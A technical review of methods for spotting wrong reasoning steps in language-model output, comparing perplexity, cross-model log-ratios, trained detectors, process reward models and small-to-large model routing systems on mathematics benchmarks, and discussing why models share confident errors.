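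With reasoning, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MMLU rose from 54.6% to 77.4%, but the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.718 to 0.642. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.6% and AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.761. After reasoning, the models gave high probability even to wrong answers. This agrees with Althoubi's suggestion that a model settles on an answer during its reasoning, before writing the answer down. Reasoning also corrected many mistakes, and AUROC may have fallen partly because those that remained were already harder to detect.

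In a larger experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested eight detection methods on longer answers and summaries. Detection was worse with reasoning in 440 of 768 combinations (57%) of model, prompt, dataset, method and way of judging answers, not much more than the half expected by chance. Without reasoning, more elaborate detectors usually beat perplexity, but many lost this advantage with reasoning.

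For perplexity alone, the result depended heavily on how the researchers judged answers correct. Reasoning made detection worse in 41 of 48 cases when they compared the wording with a reference answer, but in 23 of 48 when they compared the meaning. Longer answers written after reasoning may express the right fact in different words, so some of the apparent decline could come from correct answers being labeled wrong. These tests covered only final answers and summaries, so they don't show whether reasoning makes individual wrong steps harder to find.

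### Perplexity and trained detectors on single steps

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, tested perplexity on labelled reasoning steps. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions with one step per line, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, graded each step after being given the correct answer. To check the grading, the researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 on 17,067 steps from PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions with human labels for each step. Its grades matched the human labels 95% of the time.

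Ni and colleagues report PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the detector flags. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. Random guessing gives a value equal to the proportion of wrong steps, so the figures can't be compared with AUROCs. The table gives results for MATH, GSM8K and ProofNet (a set of university-level proof problems).

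| Method | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.153 |
| Perplexity | 0.205 | 0.099 | 0.176 |
| Entropy | 0.212 | 0.122 | 0.185 |
| Probability of the whole step | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.194 |
| Trained head, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.465 | 0.616 | 0.243 |
| Trained head, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.260 |
| Process reward model trained on PRM800K | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 |

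Perplexity was only slightly better than guessing on all three mathematics benchmarks, and worse than guessing on four of the five benchmarks that covered planning and general questions. Multiplying the token probabilities without correcting for length worked better than perplexity on all three mathematics ones. That may mean that longer steps were more often wrong, but the table alone isn't enough to establish this.

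The trained heads are small neural networks with fewer than 10 million parameters. At each position, they take the writing model's most likely next tokens, the logits for those tokens, and the model's attention to the preceding few tokens. They performed much better than perplexity even though both drew on the same model, so averaging the probabilities of the written tokens appears to discard much of the useful information. R2R's router, which also used the small model's logits and internal state, supports the same conclusion.

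Training a head required about 32,000 solutions with a label for each step. Labels from Qwen3-8B itself worked about as well as labels from a stronger model. Heads trained only on mathematics also beat the much larger process reward models on planning tasks. Combining a head with the best process reward model raised PR-AUC on MATH from 0.586 to 0.613, so the two methods don't find exactly the same errors. Ni and colleagues computed all their probability scores from the model that wrote the solution, so they did not test a comparison with a large model.

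In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained TokenHD, a detector that reads a finished solution and gives each token a probability of being part of an error, without generating any text. It comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For the training data, four other models marked the wrong passages in solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and about 49,000 examples remained after filtering.

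On four mathematics benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version of TokenHD separated wrong tokens from correct ones within solutions that contained errors, with AUROCs between 0.874 and 0.900. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels. Min and colleagues compared TokenHD with prompted models and process reward models but not with perplexity or entropy, so their study doesn't show how much better it is than a simple probability score on the same tokens.

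In correct MATH500 solutions, the largest version of TokenHD wrongly marked 1.3% of tokens as errors, and the smallest marked 5.2%. TokenHD was less reliable on text from some other models. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 64.6% for wrong tokens in MATH500 solutions by GPT-4o-mini but only 41.4% for those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding Gemini's solutions and programming examples to the training data raised the F1 for Gemini's solutions only to 42.5%. A developer would therefore need to test such a detector on the small model's own output before relying on it.

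### Training a log-ratio to grade steps

A log-ratio between two models can also become a process reward model through training. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model and train one of them on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is right. If $p_T$ is the trained copy's probability and $p_0$ the original's, the reward for a step $s$ is

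$$r(s) = \beta \sum_{t \in s} \log \frac{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The trained copy takes the place of the large model and the original takes the place of the small one, but the sign is reversed, so a low reward suggests an error. The formula also adds up the token scores instead of averaging them.

During training, the total reward goes up for solutions with correct answers and down for those with wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting step scores implicit process rewards because the training never uses step labels. Their mathematical argument begins with a partial solution $u$ and all its possible continuations $v$:

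$$\sum_v p_0(v \mid u)\,\frac{p_T(u,v)}{p_0(u,v)} = \frac{p_T(u)}{p_0(u)} \sum_v p_T(v \mid u) = \frac{p_T(u)}{p_0(u)}$$

The first step splits each joint probability into the probability of $u$ and the probability of $v$ given $u$, and the original model's probability of $v$ given $u$ cancels. The ratio for a partial solution is therefore the average ratio of the complete solutions the original model might write from there. If the ratio for complete solutions reflects whether they are correct, the ratio for a partial solution reflects how likely it is to lead to a correct one.

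This identity holds for any two language models, including an ordinary small and large model that haven't been trained to judge answers. But their ratio on a complete solution may depend on wording and style as much as on correctness. Yuan and colleagues' training links the ratio to correct answers, so their results don't show how well a perplexity ratio works without that training.

The test used the rewards to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500. Each solution's score was the lowest reward among its steps, and the system chose the solution with the highest score. Averaged over the three models that wrote the solutions, the best version of the method chose a correct solution for 50.4% of problems. The log-probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B alone, without further training, achieved 45.8%, and a process reward model trained on automatically generated step labels achieved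 47.8%. Leaving the original model out of the formula after training caused little or no loss of accuracy, so most of the benefit in this test did not come from dividing by a second model's probability.

### Locating the first error

A detector can choose a good solution without knowing where a bad one went wrong. ProcessBench tests error location more directly by requiring the detector to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and the other on correct solutions. *FreePRM* (2025) reports that one 8-billion-parameter process reward model accepted 98.4% of the correct GSM8K solutions but located the first error in only 24.2% of those with errors. Its F1 was 38.8%, far below the simple average of 61.3%.

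In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested implicit process rewards in both ways. They also tested a version that trains the average log-ratio of every partial solution, not just the total, to predict whether the final answer will be right. The table gives percentages.

| Model | ProcessBench F1, original method | ProcessBench F1, new version | Correct solution chosen, original method | Correct solution chosen, new version |
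|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

For three of the four models, the two versions were almost equally good at choosing solutions, but the new version was clearly better at locating errors. A score's success at choosing solutions is therefore poor evidence that it can find the wrong step.

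Gao and colleagues explain that the original training constrains only the total of the step rewards. Suppose a four-step solution goes wrong at step three and should have a total reward of −4. Step rewards of 0, 0, −4 and 0 fit that label, but so do four rewards of −1, which don't show where the mistake is. The model may also learn to reward formatting that happens to accompany correct answers. ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the training solutions, which may have lowered the scores further.

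The new version has a related weakness. If a solution fails, training lowers the score of every partial solution leading up to it, including those that end before the first error. Gao and colleagues intend the score to measure the chance of eventual success, not the correctness of each step. A correct step that leads into difficult algebra can lower that chance, and a wrong step can leave it high if the model often corrects itself. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between two kinds of process reward model.

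Using these scores to locate errors also requires a threshold. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used the threshold for implicit process rewards that gave the highest F1 on the MATH portion of ProcessBench. Choosing the threshold this way required step labels, even though the training may not.

Step labels also remain valuable in training. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that its method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on the MATH portion of ProcessBench, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step-level training, was the strongest overall. Probabilities may help produce such labels with less effort. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scored steps by whether they moved a model toward the known correct answer, then trained a process reward model on those scores. It located errors better than a model trained on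 labels from repeated sampling. This method needs the correct answer to prepare the training data, but the trained model can grade steps without it.

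## Does acting on the scores improve a small model's answers?

A score too weak to show that a step is wrong may still help choose between several versions of that step. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, used a large model's token probabilities to choose between versions of a small model's steps, and raised the small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 92.5%. The large model wrote none of the text. Other systems have the large model rewrite the steps that look worst, which requires judging each step on its own.

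### Choosing among short continuations

Chegini and Feizi's method, chunk-level guided generation, builds a solution in short chunks. The small model reads the question and samples 8, 16 or 32 possible next chunks, usually 20 tokens long. The large model scores them all in parallel. The system adds the best-scoring chunk to the solution, and the small model samples again from the longer text. This repeats until the chosen chunk contains the end-of-answer token.

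They tested two scoring rules. The likelihood rule uses only the large model's average log-probability over the $n$ tokens of a chunk $c$:

$$S_{\text{likelihood}}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in c} \log p_L(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The contrastive rule subtracts the small model's average:

$$S_{\text{contrastive}}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in c} \left[\log p_L(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right] = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in c} \ell_t$$

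This is the mean log-ratio with its sign reversed, so the contrastive rule picks the chunk with the lowest perplexity ratio. The likelihood rule picks the chunk with the lowest cross-model perplexity.

The two rules can pick different chunks. Suppose one chunk is a stock phrase, and the small and large models give its tokens average probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88. Another chunk sets up the right equation, with averages of 0.50 and 0.80. The likelihood rule picks the stock phrase. The contrastive rule picks the equation, because the large model gives it a much higher probability than the small model does.

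A resampling argument suggests why the subtraction should help. The small model writes chunk $c$ with probability $p_S(c)$. If the system then chose among many candidates with probability proportional to $p_L(c)/p_S(c)$, the chance of ending up with $c$ would be proportional to

$$p_S(c) \times \frac{p_L(c)}{p_S(c)} = p_L(c)$$

The resulting text would read as if the large model had written it. Weighting by $p_L(c)$ alone would give $p_S(c)\,p_L(c)$, which still favours chunks the small model is likely to write. The argument is only approximate, because Chegini and Feizi always take the top candidate instead of drawing one at random. It also implies that the method can improve accuracy by imitating the large model, whether or not the discarded chunks contain mistakes.

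### Accuracy with guidance

The main experiment paired Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-32B. Chegini and Feizi compared guidance with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among 32 complete solutions, and with a search guided by a 72-billion-parameter process reward model. That search also picks the best of 32 candidates, but each candidate is a whole step rather than a chunk. For each benchmark, they chose the chunk length that made the number of scoring rounds as close as possible to the search's. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. Minerva Math has 272 mathematics problems, and AMC23 has 40 from a high-school contest.

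| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva Math | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 55.6 | 52.8 | 19.1 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Majority voting | 79.7 | 63.0 | 26.1 | 34.2 | 4.4 |
| Reward-model search | 92.3 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Likelihood rule | 90.4 | 68.2 | 36.0 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Contrastive rule | 92.5 | 69.6 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 11.1 |
| Large model alone | 94.8 | 78.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 16.7 |

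The small model generated every word of the guided solutions, so the gains over the small model alone must come from the selection. In TrigReason, by contrast, some of the gain could come from handing more steps to a stronger model. Guidance also matched or beat the reward model on most benchmarks, although the large model had no training in grading steps.

With Llama models of 1 and 70 billion parameters, the contrastive rule reached 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 56.0% for majority voting and 77.3% for the reward-model search. The large model alone scored 95.1%.

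With 20-token chunks, subtracting the small model's score added an average of 2.8 points for the Qwen pair and 2.2 for the Llama pair across all five benchmarks and all three numbers of candidates. Without the two small contests, AMC23 and AIME24, the average gain was still 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.9 for Llama. The perplexity ratio was therefore a somewhat better guide than cross-model perplexity, but most of the benefit came from the large model's probabilities.

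Part of the improvement may come from fewer formatting errors rather than better reasoning. The prompt told the models to return their reasoning and answer in a fixed data format, and the researchers read the answer from one field. A large model's scores could steer a small model away from breaking the format. Chegini and Feizi don't report how often that happened.

Guidance helped less when the small model was stronger. When Qwen2.5-72B guided Qwen2.5-7B with 16 candidates, the contrastive rule averaged 63.7% over the five benchmarks, 1.5 points below the reward-model search. Majority voting averaged 60.1% and the large model alone 64.1%. On GSM8K, majority voting scored 91.9%, just above the contrastive rule's 91.7%. Chegini and Feizi suggest that the two models were too close in ability for their probabilities to separate the candidates well.

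### Why scoring finished answers failed

The same large model's likelihoods were a poor way to choose between complete solutions. When the solution with the highest average log-probability was chosen, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 55.8% with 8 candidates to 52.6% with 32, while majority voting rose from 56.6% to 63.0%. On GSM8K, choosing by likelihood did slightly better than voting, but scored only 80.7% with 32 candidates.

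Chegini and Feizi argue that scoring comes too late, because by the end the small model has already followed wrong paths that no scorer can correct. This isn't the whole explanation, because in their own results at least one of 32 finished solutions was correct for 83.8% of the MATH500 problems, and the scorer often failed to select a correct one.

Averaging over a long text is one likely reason. A wrong digit with a ratio of 19.2 raises the perplexity ratio of a 20-token chunk to 1.16 if the two models assign equal probabilities to every other token. In a 500-token solution, it raises the ratio to only 1.006, and ordinary differences in wording can easily outweigh that. The large model also tends to assign high probability to the text after a mistake, as it did with the final answer to the ice-cube problem. Each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong but predictable solution to get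 the best score.

Choosing chunk by chunk avoids much of this. All the candidates continue the same text, so their scores reflect only the next few tokens, and the system can discard an error before later text builds on it. For the Llama pair with 8 candidates, guidance scored 71.3% on GSM8K, slightly above the 70.5% that a perfect judge could have reached by choosing among 8 finished solutions.

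### Length bias and chunk length

Chegini and Feizi cut the text every 20 tokens instead of scoring natural reasoning steps because they found that the large model gave longer steps a higher average probability, even though the average already divides by length. A system choosing between steps of different lengths would therefore tend to pick the longer ones.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, trace this bias to the first token of each step, which usually has low probability but affects the average less when the step is long. They found the pattern in a study of how to choose training data, in which Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16,000 solutions by four larger models.

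One of their examples is the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered." Its average log-probability was −2.15, a perplexity of 8.6. A 67-token step that also opened with "But again" averaged −0.41, a perplexity of 1.5. Leaving out the first token raises the averages to about −1.51 and −0.33, which removes only a third of the gap. The second token of the short step was also improbable, so starting a new thought can lower the probability of more than one token.

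Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. The first drops the first token of every step, and the second estimates the effect of having many first tokens and subtracts it. Models trained on solutions chosen with these corrections were, on average, about 6.3% and 9.1% more accurate, respectively, than models trained on solutions chosen by an earlier likelihood method. The second correction did better and keeps the first tokens, so they probably carry some useful information.

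This bias should affect the perplexity ratio less. If both models give the opening word a probability of 0.002, its log-ratio is zero, so there is nothing to dilute. Chegini and Feizi measured the bias only for the large model's probabilities and did not try the contrastive rule on natural steps. Their results show that fixed-length chunks work but don't establish whether a perplexity ratio needs them.

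Chunk length affects accuracy. For the Qwen pair, accuracy was stable at 10 and 20 tokens. At 50 tokens, it began to fall on GSM8K and Minerva Math but peaked on MATH500. It fell further at 100 tokens and sharply at 2,048, which is long enough to hold a complete solution.

### Ranking is easier than judging

Choosing the chunk with the lowest perplexity ratio from 32 candidates requires no threshold. Suppose three candidates at an easy point in a solution have ratios of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.40, and only the last is wrong. At a harder point, three candidates have ratios of 1.45, 1.80 and 2.40, and only the first is right. Choosing the lowest ratio gives a correct chunk both times, but any threshold that flags the wrong chunk at 1.40 would also flag the correct one at 1.45.

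A system that ranks candidates also doesn't have to detect when they are all wrong. It keeps the least suspect one and continues. When they are all right, it discards all but one without harming the answer. In an error detector, accepting a wrong candidate would be a miss, and rejecting a right one would be a false alarm.

Chegini and Feizi measured the accuracy of final answers and did not label individual chunks as right or wrong. Their results therefore don't show what share of wrong steps a perplexity ratio would catch, how many correct steps it would flag, or whether it could find the first error in a finished solution. They tested only mathematics, and only pairs of models from the same family.

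### Rewriting suspect steps

The system in *TRIM* (Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has to judge individual steps. The small model writes a step, and a separate process reward model with 7 billion parameters grades it. If the grade is below a threshold, the large model rewrites that step and the small model continues from there. R2R makes similar handovers one token at a time.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-3B as the small model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the large one. Kapoor and colleagues measured how many tokens the large model had to generate for the system to recover 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models. The figures are percentages of the tokens the large model would generate if it answered every question alone.

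| Method | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best router for whole questions | 54.0 | 80.7 |
| TRIM with a fixed threshold | 25.1 | 42.9 |
| TRIM with a trained policy | 17.2 | 38.0 |
| TRIM with a model of hidden errors | 18.0 | 28.2 |

The trained policy uses the current grade, the lowest earlier grade, the length of the step and its position. The last version treats the grades as noisy evidence about which of three states a solution is in: correct so far, already beyond repair, or wrong only in the latest step. Rewriting helps most in the third state. A fixed threshold can't distinguish these states, so it may trigger a rewrite in a solution that is already beyond repair. *Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing* (2026) trains a router on grades for its handover decisions as well as on whether the final answer is right.

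At the lowest of three thresholds, TRIM solved 30 MATH500 problems that the small model couldn't solve alone, and in 19 of them the large model rewrote only one step. Letting the large model finish the solution after the first flagged step was less efficient. On MATH500, it had to write 38.8% of the tokens to recover 95% of the gap, compared with 25.1% when it rewrote only the flagged steps.

These results depend on accurate grades. The lowest step grade in a solution predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.94 on MATH500 and 0.84 on AIME. Gorbett and Jana's cross-model perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.62 on whole GSM8K answers, although with different models and problems. When Kapoor and colleagues made the grades noisier, the fixed threshold needed 83.3% of the large model's tokens on OlympiadBench, up from 47.0%, while a trained policy needed 45.0%. They did not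 test a perplexity ratio in place of the reward model, but this result suggests that a ratio with a simple threshold would waste many rewrites.

### Asking the large model for a grade

*SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) needs no separate reward model. It prompts the large model to grade each of the small model's steps with a single digit from 0 to 9. Steps graded 7 or higher stay, and the large model rewrites the rest. The system ran 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the large model alone, and was 0.4 to 9.0 points more accurate under a limit of 8,192 tokens. Pan and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy mainly to the small model's shorter reasoning, which keeps more solutions within the limit.

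On AIME problems, the average grade rose with the score from a process reward model. Because this is an average over many steps, the two could still disagree about many individual steps.

Zhao and colleagues tested the judge more directly while developing TrigReason. On the 30 AIME24 problems, QwQ-32B rejected 56.8% of the small model's steps and 53.4% of its own. They conclude that the grades reflect style and strategy more than validity. The similar rates show that the judge barely distinguished the two models' work, but its rejections of its own steps were not necessarily all mistaken. QwQ-32B solved only 29.2% of these problems under the same token limit, so some of its steps were probably wrong, and others may have been sound but not useful.

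In a second test, on three problems that the small model could solve, the judge rejected between 50.1% and 80.9% of the steps in the small model's correct solutions. Zhao and colleagues also had four large models grade the same set of solutions, and the average grades ranged from 1.87 to 8.93. With a cut-off of 7, the harshest judge would reject nearly everything and the most lenient would accept nearly everything. A difference in overall harshness would not matter if the judges were only ranking candidates.

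Judges can also be too lenient. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge, SpecReason kept many weak steps and lost accuracy. In *ConfSpec*, Liu and He (2026) found a similar problem when they ran SpecReason with a 32,000-token limit. With DeepSeek-R1 models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, it scored 38.3% on AIME24 at a cut-off of 7, compared with 68.5% for the large model alone. A cut-off of 9 raised accuracy to 60.2% but made the system slower than the large model. Liu and He attribute the lost accuracy to fluent but wrong steps that the judge accepted.

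*GlimpRouter* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with random handovers, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. The table shows averages over the paper's five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and programming.

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 49.2% | 95 |
| Random handovers | 52.2% | 138 |
| SpecReason | 53.9% | 186 |
| GlimpRouter | 55.1% | 152 |
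| Large model alone | 54.1% | 227 |

Using SpecReason's judge gained only 1.7 points over random handovers and took longer. With a different large model, the gain was 1.0 point. The small model was already close to the large one on most of these benchmarks, which left little room for differences between methods.

GlimpRouter, Zeng and colleagues' own system, uses only the small model's entropy at the first token of each step to decide which model writes the step. If the entropy is high, the large model writes it. High entropy indicates low confidence, so GlimpRouter's success fits better with SMART and STEER than with TrigReason's overconfidence rule.

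### What each approach asks of the large model

The approaches differ in how much the large model has to read and how much it has to write.

| Approach | Large model reads to score | Large model writes | Extra model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk-level guidance | Every candidate chunk | Nothing | None |
| TRIM | Nothing | Flagged steps | Process reward model |
| SpecReason | Every step, with a grading prompt | A digit per step, and rejected steps | None |

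A large model can read tokens faster than it can write them, but chunk-level guidance makes it read many more than it would write. On GSM8K with 8 candidates, the large model scored an average of 9.1 rounds of 20-token chunks, or about 1,460 tokens per problem. With 32 candidates and the same number of rounds, it would score about 5,800 tokens. It needed only 164 tokens to write its own solution.

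Estimates of how much work reading takes vary widely. Kapoor and colleagues put it at 10% to 15% of the work of writing the same number of tokens. At that rate, scoring 5,800 tokens would take as much work as writing 580 to 870, several times the work of producing the large model's own solution. Pan and colleagues estimate that reading about 70 new tokens takes as long as writing one or two, which would make the scoring equivalent to writing 83 to 166 tokens. Their estimate is for one short passage at a time, so it may be too low for 32 chunks at once.

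The small model adds to this work because it has to write all 32 candidates. Chegini and Feizi report no running times. The large model alone was also more accurate on GSM8K, so guidance is only practical there if it saves time or computation, which nobody has measured. Scoring one finished solution in a single pass would take far less computation, but it would not provide alternatives to choose from.

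Kapoor and colleagues measured the time per problem on MATH500. Qwen2.5-32B alone took 17.1 seconds. TRIM with a 1.5-billion-parameter small model took between 6.2 and 12.1 seconds, depending on the threshold, even though the reward model graded every step.

Speed and cost also depend on where the models run. Pan and colleagues ran both models on the same hardware, where a quick grade after each step adds little delay. Zhao and colleagues ran the small model locally and reached the large one over the internet. In that setup, SpecReason took 22% longer and cost 42% more than the large model alone, because every step required a paid request. Chunk-level guidance would need a request for every chunk. If the local hardware can run TRIM's 7-billion-parameter reward model alongside the small model, TRIM could contact the large model only about flagged steps.

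## Which confident errors go undetected?

A confident error has low perplexity under the small model, so a search for high perplexity will miss it. TrigReason's share of low-perplexity tokens may flag the error, but it also flags many sound steps. Comparing the small model's perplexity with a large model's works better if the large model gives the wrong token a low probability.

A medical example shows the kind of error that a second model might catch. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) prints two answers to the same exam question, one from Qwen 3.5 9B and one from the larger Qwen 3.7 Plus. Both explanations are fluent, confident and about equally long, but they differ on one anatomical fact that decides the answer. The paper didn't measure perplexity, but suppose the small model gave the false claim a probability of 0.9 and the large model gave it 0.05. The small model's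 token perplexity would be 1.1, too low to suggest an error, while the ratio between the two models' perplexities would be 18.

The large model would not catch every such error. On MedMCQA, the medical entrance-exam questions that the example comes from, Qwen 3.7 Plus answered 83.8% correctly and Qwen 3.5 9B answered 74.1%. Without the answer options, their scores fell to 48.5% and 36.8%, so the larger model was wrong more than half the time.

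The misses have different causes, and a better large model doesn't help equally with all of them.

| Cause | Why the comparison misses it | Would a better large model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Both models find the wrong token likely | Often, but some errors remain |
| Inherited error | The wrong token follows from an earlier mistake | Only in catching the earlier mistake |
| Omission | The missing text has no tokens to score | Sometimes |
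| Memorised pattern | Both models may have learned the same pattern | If it relies less on the pattern |
| Slip in long, predictable text | Averaging hides one bad token | Very little |

### Shared errors

Several studies have measured how often different models make the same mistake. They compare final answers, not steps or token probabilities, so they only indicate how often a perplexity ratio might fail.

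*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, which covered 71 models, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

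Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer each question in ten benchmarks, including GSM8K, five times. For each pair of models, they calculated the expected agreement from the two models' error rates and how often other models settled on the same wrong answer. Their score is 0 when agreement is no higher than expected and 1 when it is as high as possible.

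The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Tieman and Markou measured similarity by how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten the other's, after correcting for how often each character occurred. Even the least similar pairs therefore shared more errors than expected, though the excess was about half as large as for the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing a dissimilar model as a checker improves error detection.

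In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared the errors of 15 models and found that they were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of easier benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder benchmark. These correlations measure whether two models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer.

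Two models' accuracy can predict how often they agree on wrong answers better than whether they come from the same company. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to this rate of agreement. On the 71-model leaderboard, coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points to the predicted rate, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points, the same increase in accuracy added 5.0, and sharing an architecture added 7.6.

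The regression implies that a better large model does not make a worse checker when the small model is weak. If one model is a standard deviation below average in accuracy and the other is a standard deviation above, their predicted agreement is 2 to 3 points lower than for two average models. Agreement is highest when both models are accurate.

A stronger large model also makes fewer errors that it could share. The proportion of the small model's wrong answers that the large model shares is

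$$P(\text{large wrong} \mid \text{small wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

Suppose one large model is wrong on half the questions that the small model misses, and gives the same wrong answer as the small model in 60% of those cases. It then shares 30% of the small model's errors. A better large model might be wrong on 20% of those same questions and give the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases. It would share 14% of the small model's errors, even though it agrees with the small model more often when it is wrong.

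Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems from MATH500, and every model missed the same 17 (5.2%). The most accurate model missed 16.4% of the problems, so about a third of its errors were on problems that none of the other models solved.

Even so, a large model can assign low probability to a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one. If the correct answer is 56, the small model writes 54, and the large model would have written 63, the ratio for 54 can still be high. The format of the question affects how often this happens. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with answer options and then without. At least one model answered each question correctly when given options, but every model failed on ten of the questions without them. However, open questions allow many different wrong answers, so models that fail on the same question are less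 likely to give the same answer.

Models can also be confident in the errors they share. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About 5 matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model favoured each wrong option. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 shared misses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, though the Opus result was not statistically significant. On the shared errors, GPT-4.1 repeated its chosen answer in about 85% of samples and the Claude models in about 78%. These percentages measure consistency between answers, not token probability, and the sample is small.

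Faulty answer keys probably inflate these rates. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions, out of 3,076 medical questions, that twelve models all missed. At least eight models chose the same option on 94 of them. When a newer model audited the answer keys, it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Some apparent shared errors may therefore be correct answers.

The overlap between models' errors can still mislead people who use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues marked models' answers against a stronger model's answers instead of the answer key. This inflated the weaker models' scores, because answers that matched the stronger model's mistakes counted as correct. A perplexity ratio would fail for the same reason on any step where the large model also gives the mistake a high probability. Gorbett and Jana suspected such shared weaknesses in the pair of models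 with an AUROC of 0.42.

### Inherited errors

Suppose the small model writes "17 × 6 = 112, so 112 + 8 = 120". The product should be 102 and the sum 110. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Small model's probability | Large model's probability | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 3.81 |
| 120 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The large model assigns 112 a very low probability after "17 × 6 =". But 120 follows "112 + 8 =", where it is the correct continuation. As in the ice-cube example, the ratio is therefore near 1 even though 120 is the wrong answer to the problem. By contrast, the low-perplexity share with a threshold of 1.05 counts 120 as nearly certain but not 112, because 112's probability of 0.90 gives a token perplexity of 1.11.

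A more capable large model won't raise the ratio for 120, because it is at least as good at adding 8 to 112. It can help only by giving 112 a lower probability or by giving a correction a higher probability afterwards. For example, it might give "Wait" a probability of 0.4 where the small model continues with "so". If the small model gave "so" a probability of 0.95 and the large model gave it 0.55, the ratio would be 1.7, which is a weaker warning than the original 45 and falls on a word that isn't wrong.

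*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of an inherited error. In a word problem, a hunter kills 10 wolves and 15 cougars one night. The next day he kills three fewer cougars than the night before, and three times as many wolves as cougars. The correct counts for the second day are 12 cougars and 36 wolves, but a model multiplied 3 by 3 and wrote 9 wolves. It then calculated the 12 cougars correctly, added 9 and 12 to get 21, and added the first night's 25 to get 46. The right total is 73. Both additions are correct for the numbers in them, so a large model reading them would be unlikely to flag either one.

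*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined 601 solutions with wrong answers and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. Because the sample included only solutions with wrong answers, it excluded cases where the model corrected an early error or never used it.

A detector that catches the first mistake doesn't need to catch the ones that follow from it. But if the large model shares the first mistake, the detector may not flag anything in the rest of the solution either.

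### Omissions

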